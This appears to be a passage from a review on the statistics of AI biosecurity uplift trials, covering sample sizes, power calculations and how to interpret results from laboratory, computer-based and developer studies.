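Before that trial, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory made a similar comparison with ten people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave five of them ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed the procedure and one without it did. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A reader would suspect a large effect from the first comparison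 alone and almost none from the second alone. With groups of five, the gap must be at least four people to reach the 5% level in Fisher's one-sided test.

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that power and formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. Such records are valuable. For example, they revealed that an earlier version of the assistant described buttons that did not exist on laboratory equipment. But variation between people is a reason to randomise more of them, and detailed observation of ten people cannot put a useful upper limit on the risk.

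As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if an attacker would give up after a failure only 1% of the time, the group with the model should have about 100 people, to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such case is 63%. By the rule of three, a 95% chance requires about 300 people.

A computer-based study found a much larger effect with fewer people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices answer biology questions or write code, with or without access to several models. They report that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

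The study's power came partly from its design. Ten of the participants did all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and gave nearly 400 answers. Comparing each person's answers with and without models largely cancels out their general ability, as in a comparison within prompt families. But ten people provide little information about how much the benefit varies between people. The alternation also followed a fixed order, so the assignment was not random.

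The other 47 people did longer coding tasks, and each stayed in one condition. On the longest task, the group without models scored slightly higher. About 15 people attempted it, so a one-sided test could detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The result therefore does not show that models were useless on that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone a key research paper at the start reduced the advantage of having a model.

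The two 2026 studies measured different quantities, so their results need not conflict. On many of the written questions, the models did better alone than the people using them, so participants could improve their score by copying a model's answer. A laboratory task also requires manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise advises against directly comparing uplift across written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

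Many of developers' own trials are smaller or harder to assess. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful assistance, of which four have no reported sample size. Another had 24 people in three groups of eight. A one-sided comparison of two such groups has 80% power only for effects of at least 1.24 standard deviations, even with no correction for multiple tests.

Timing makes larger trials difficult for developers. The commentary for METR notes that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new leading models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. It proposes large trials about every six months. Researchers would use the results to check the faster tests that companies run on each model. The plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do once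 it has published the weights.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a model of that kind, the company's first with open weights. The company rates the model's biological risk as limited, meaning that it does not materially shift the balance between offense and defense. Part of the evidence comes from automated knowledge tests, and Reflection AI cautions that scores on one of them, a molecular biology test, do not establish whether a model can improve a user's experimental performance. A trial with people could test this, using a margin fixed in advance. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without a model, a trial needs about 76 people per arm to have 80% power to rule out a rise of ten percentage points. The 2025 laboratory trial had that many, and its upper limit of 6.9 points would have met this margin if the researchers had set it beforehand.
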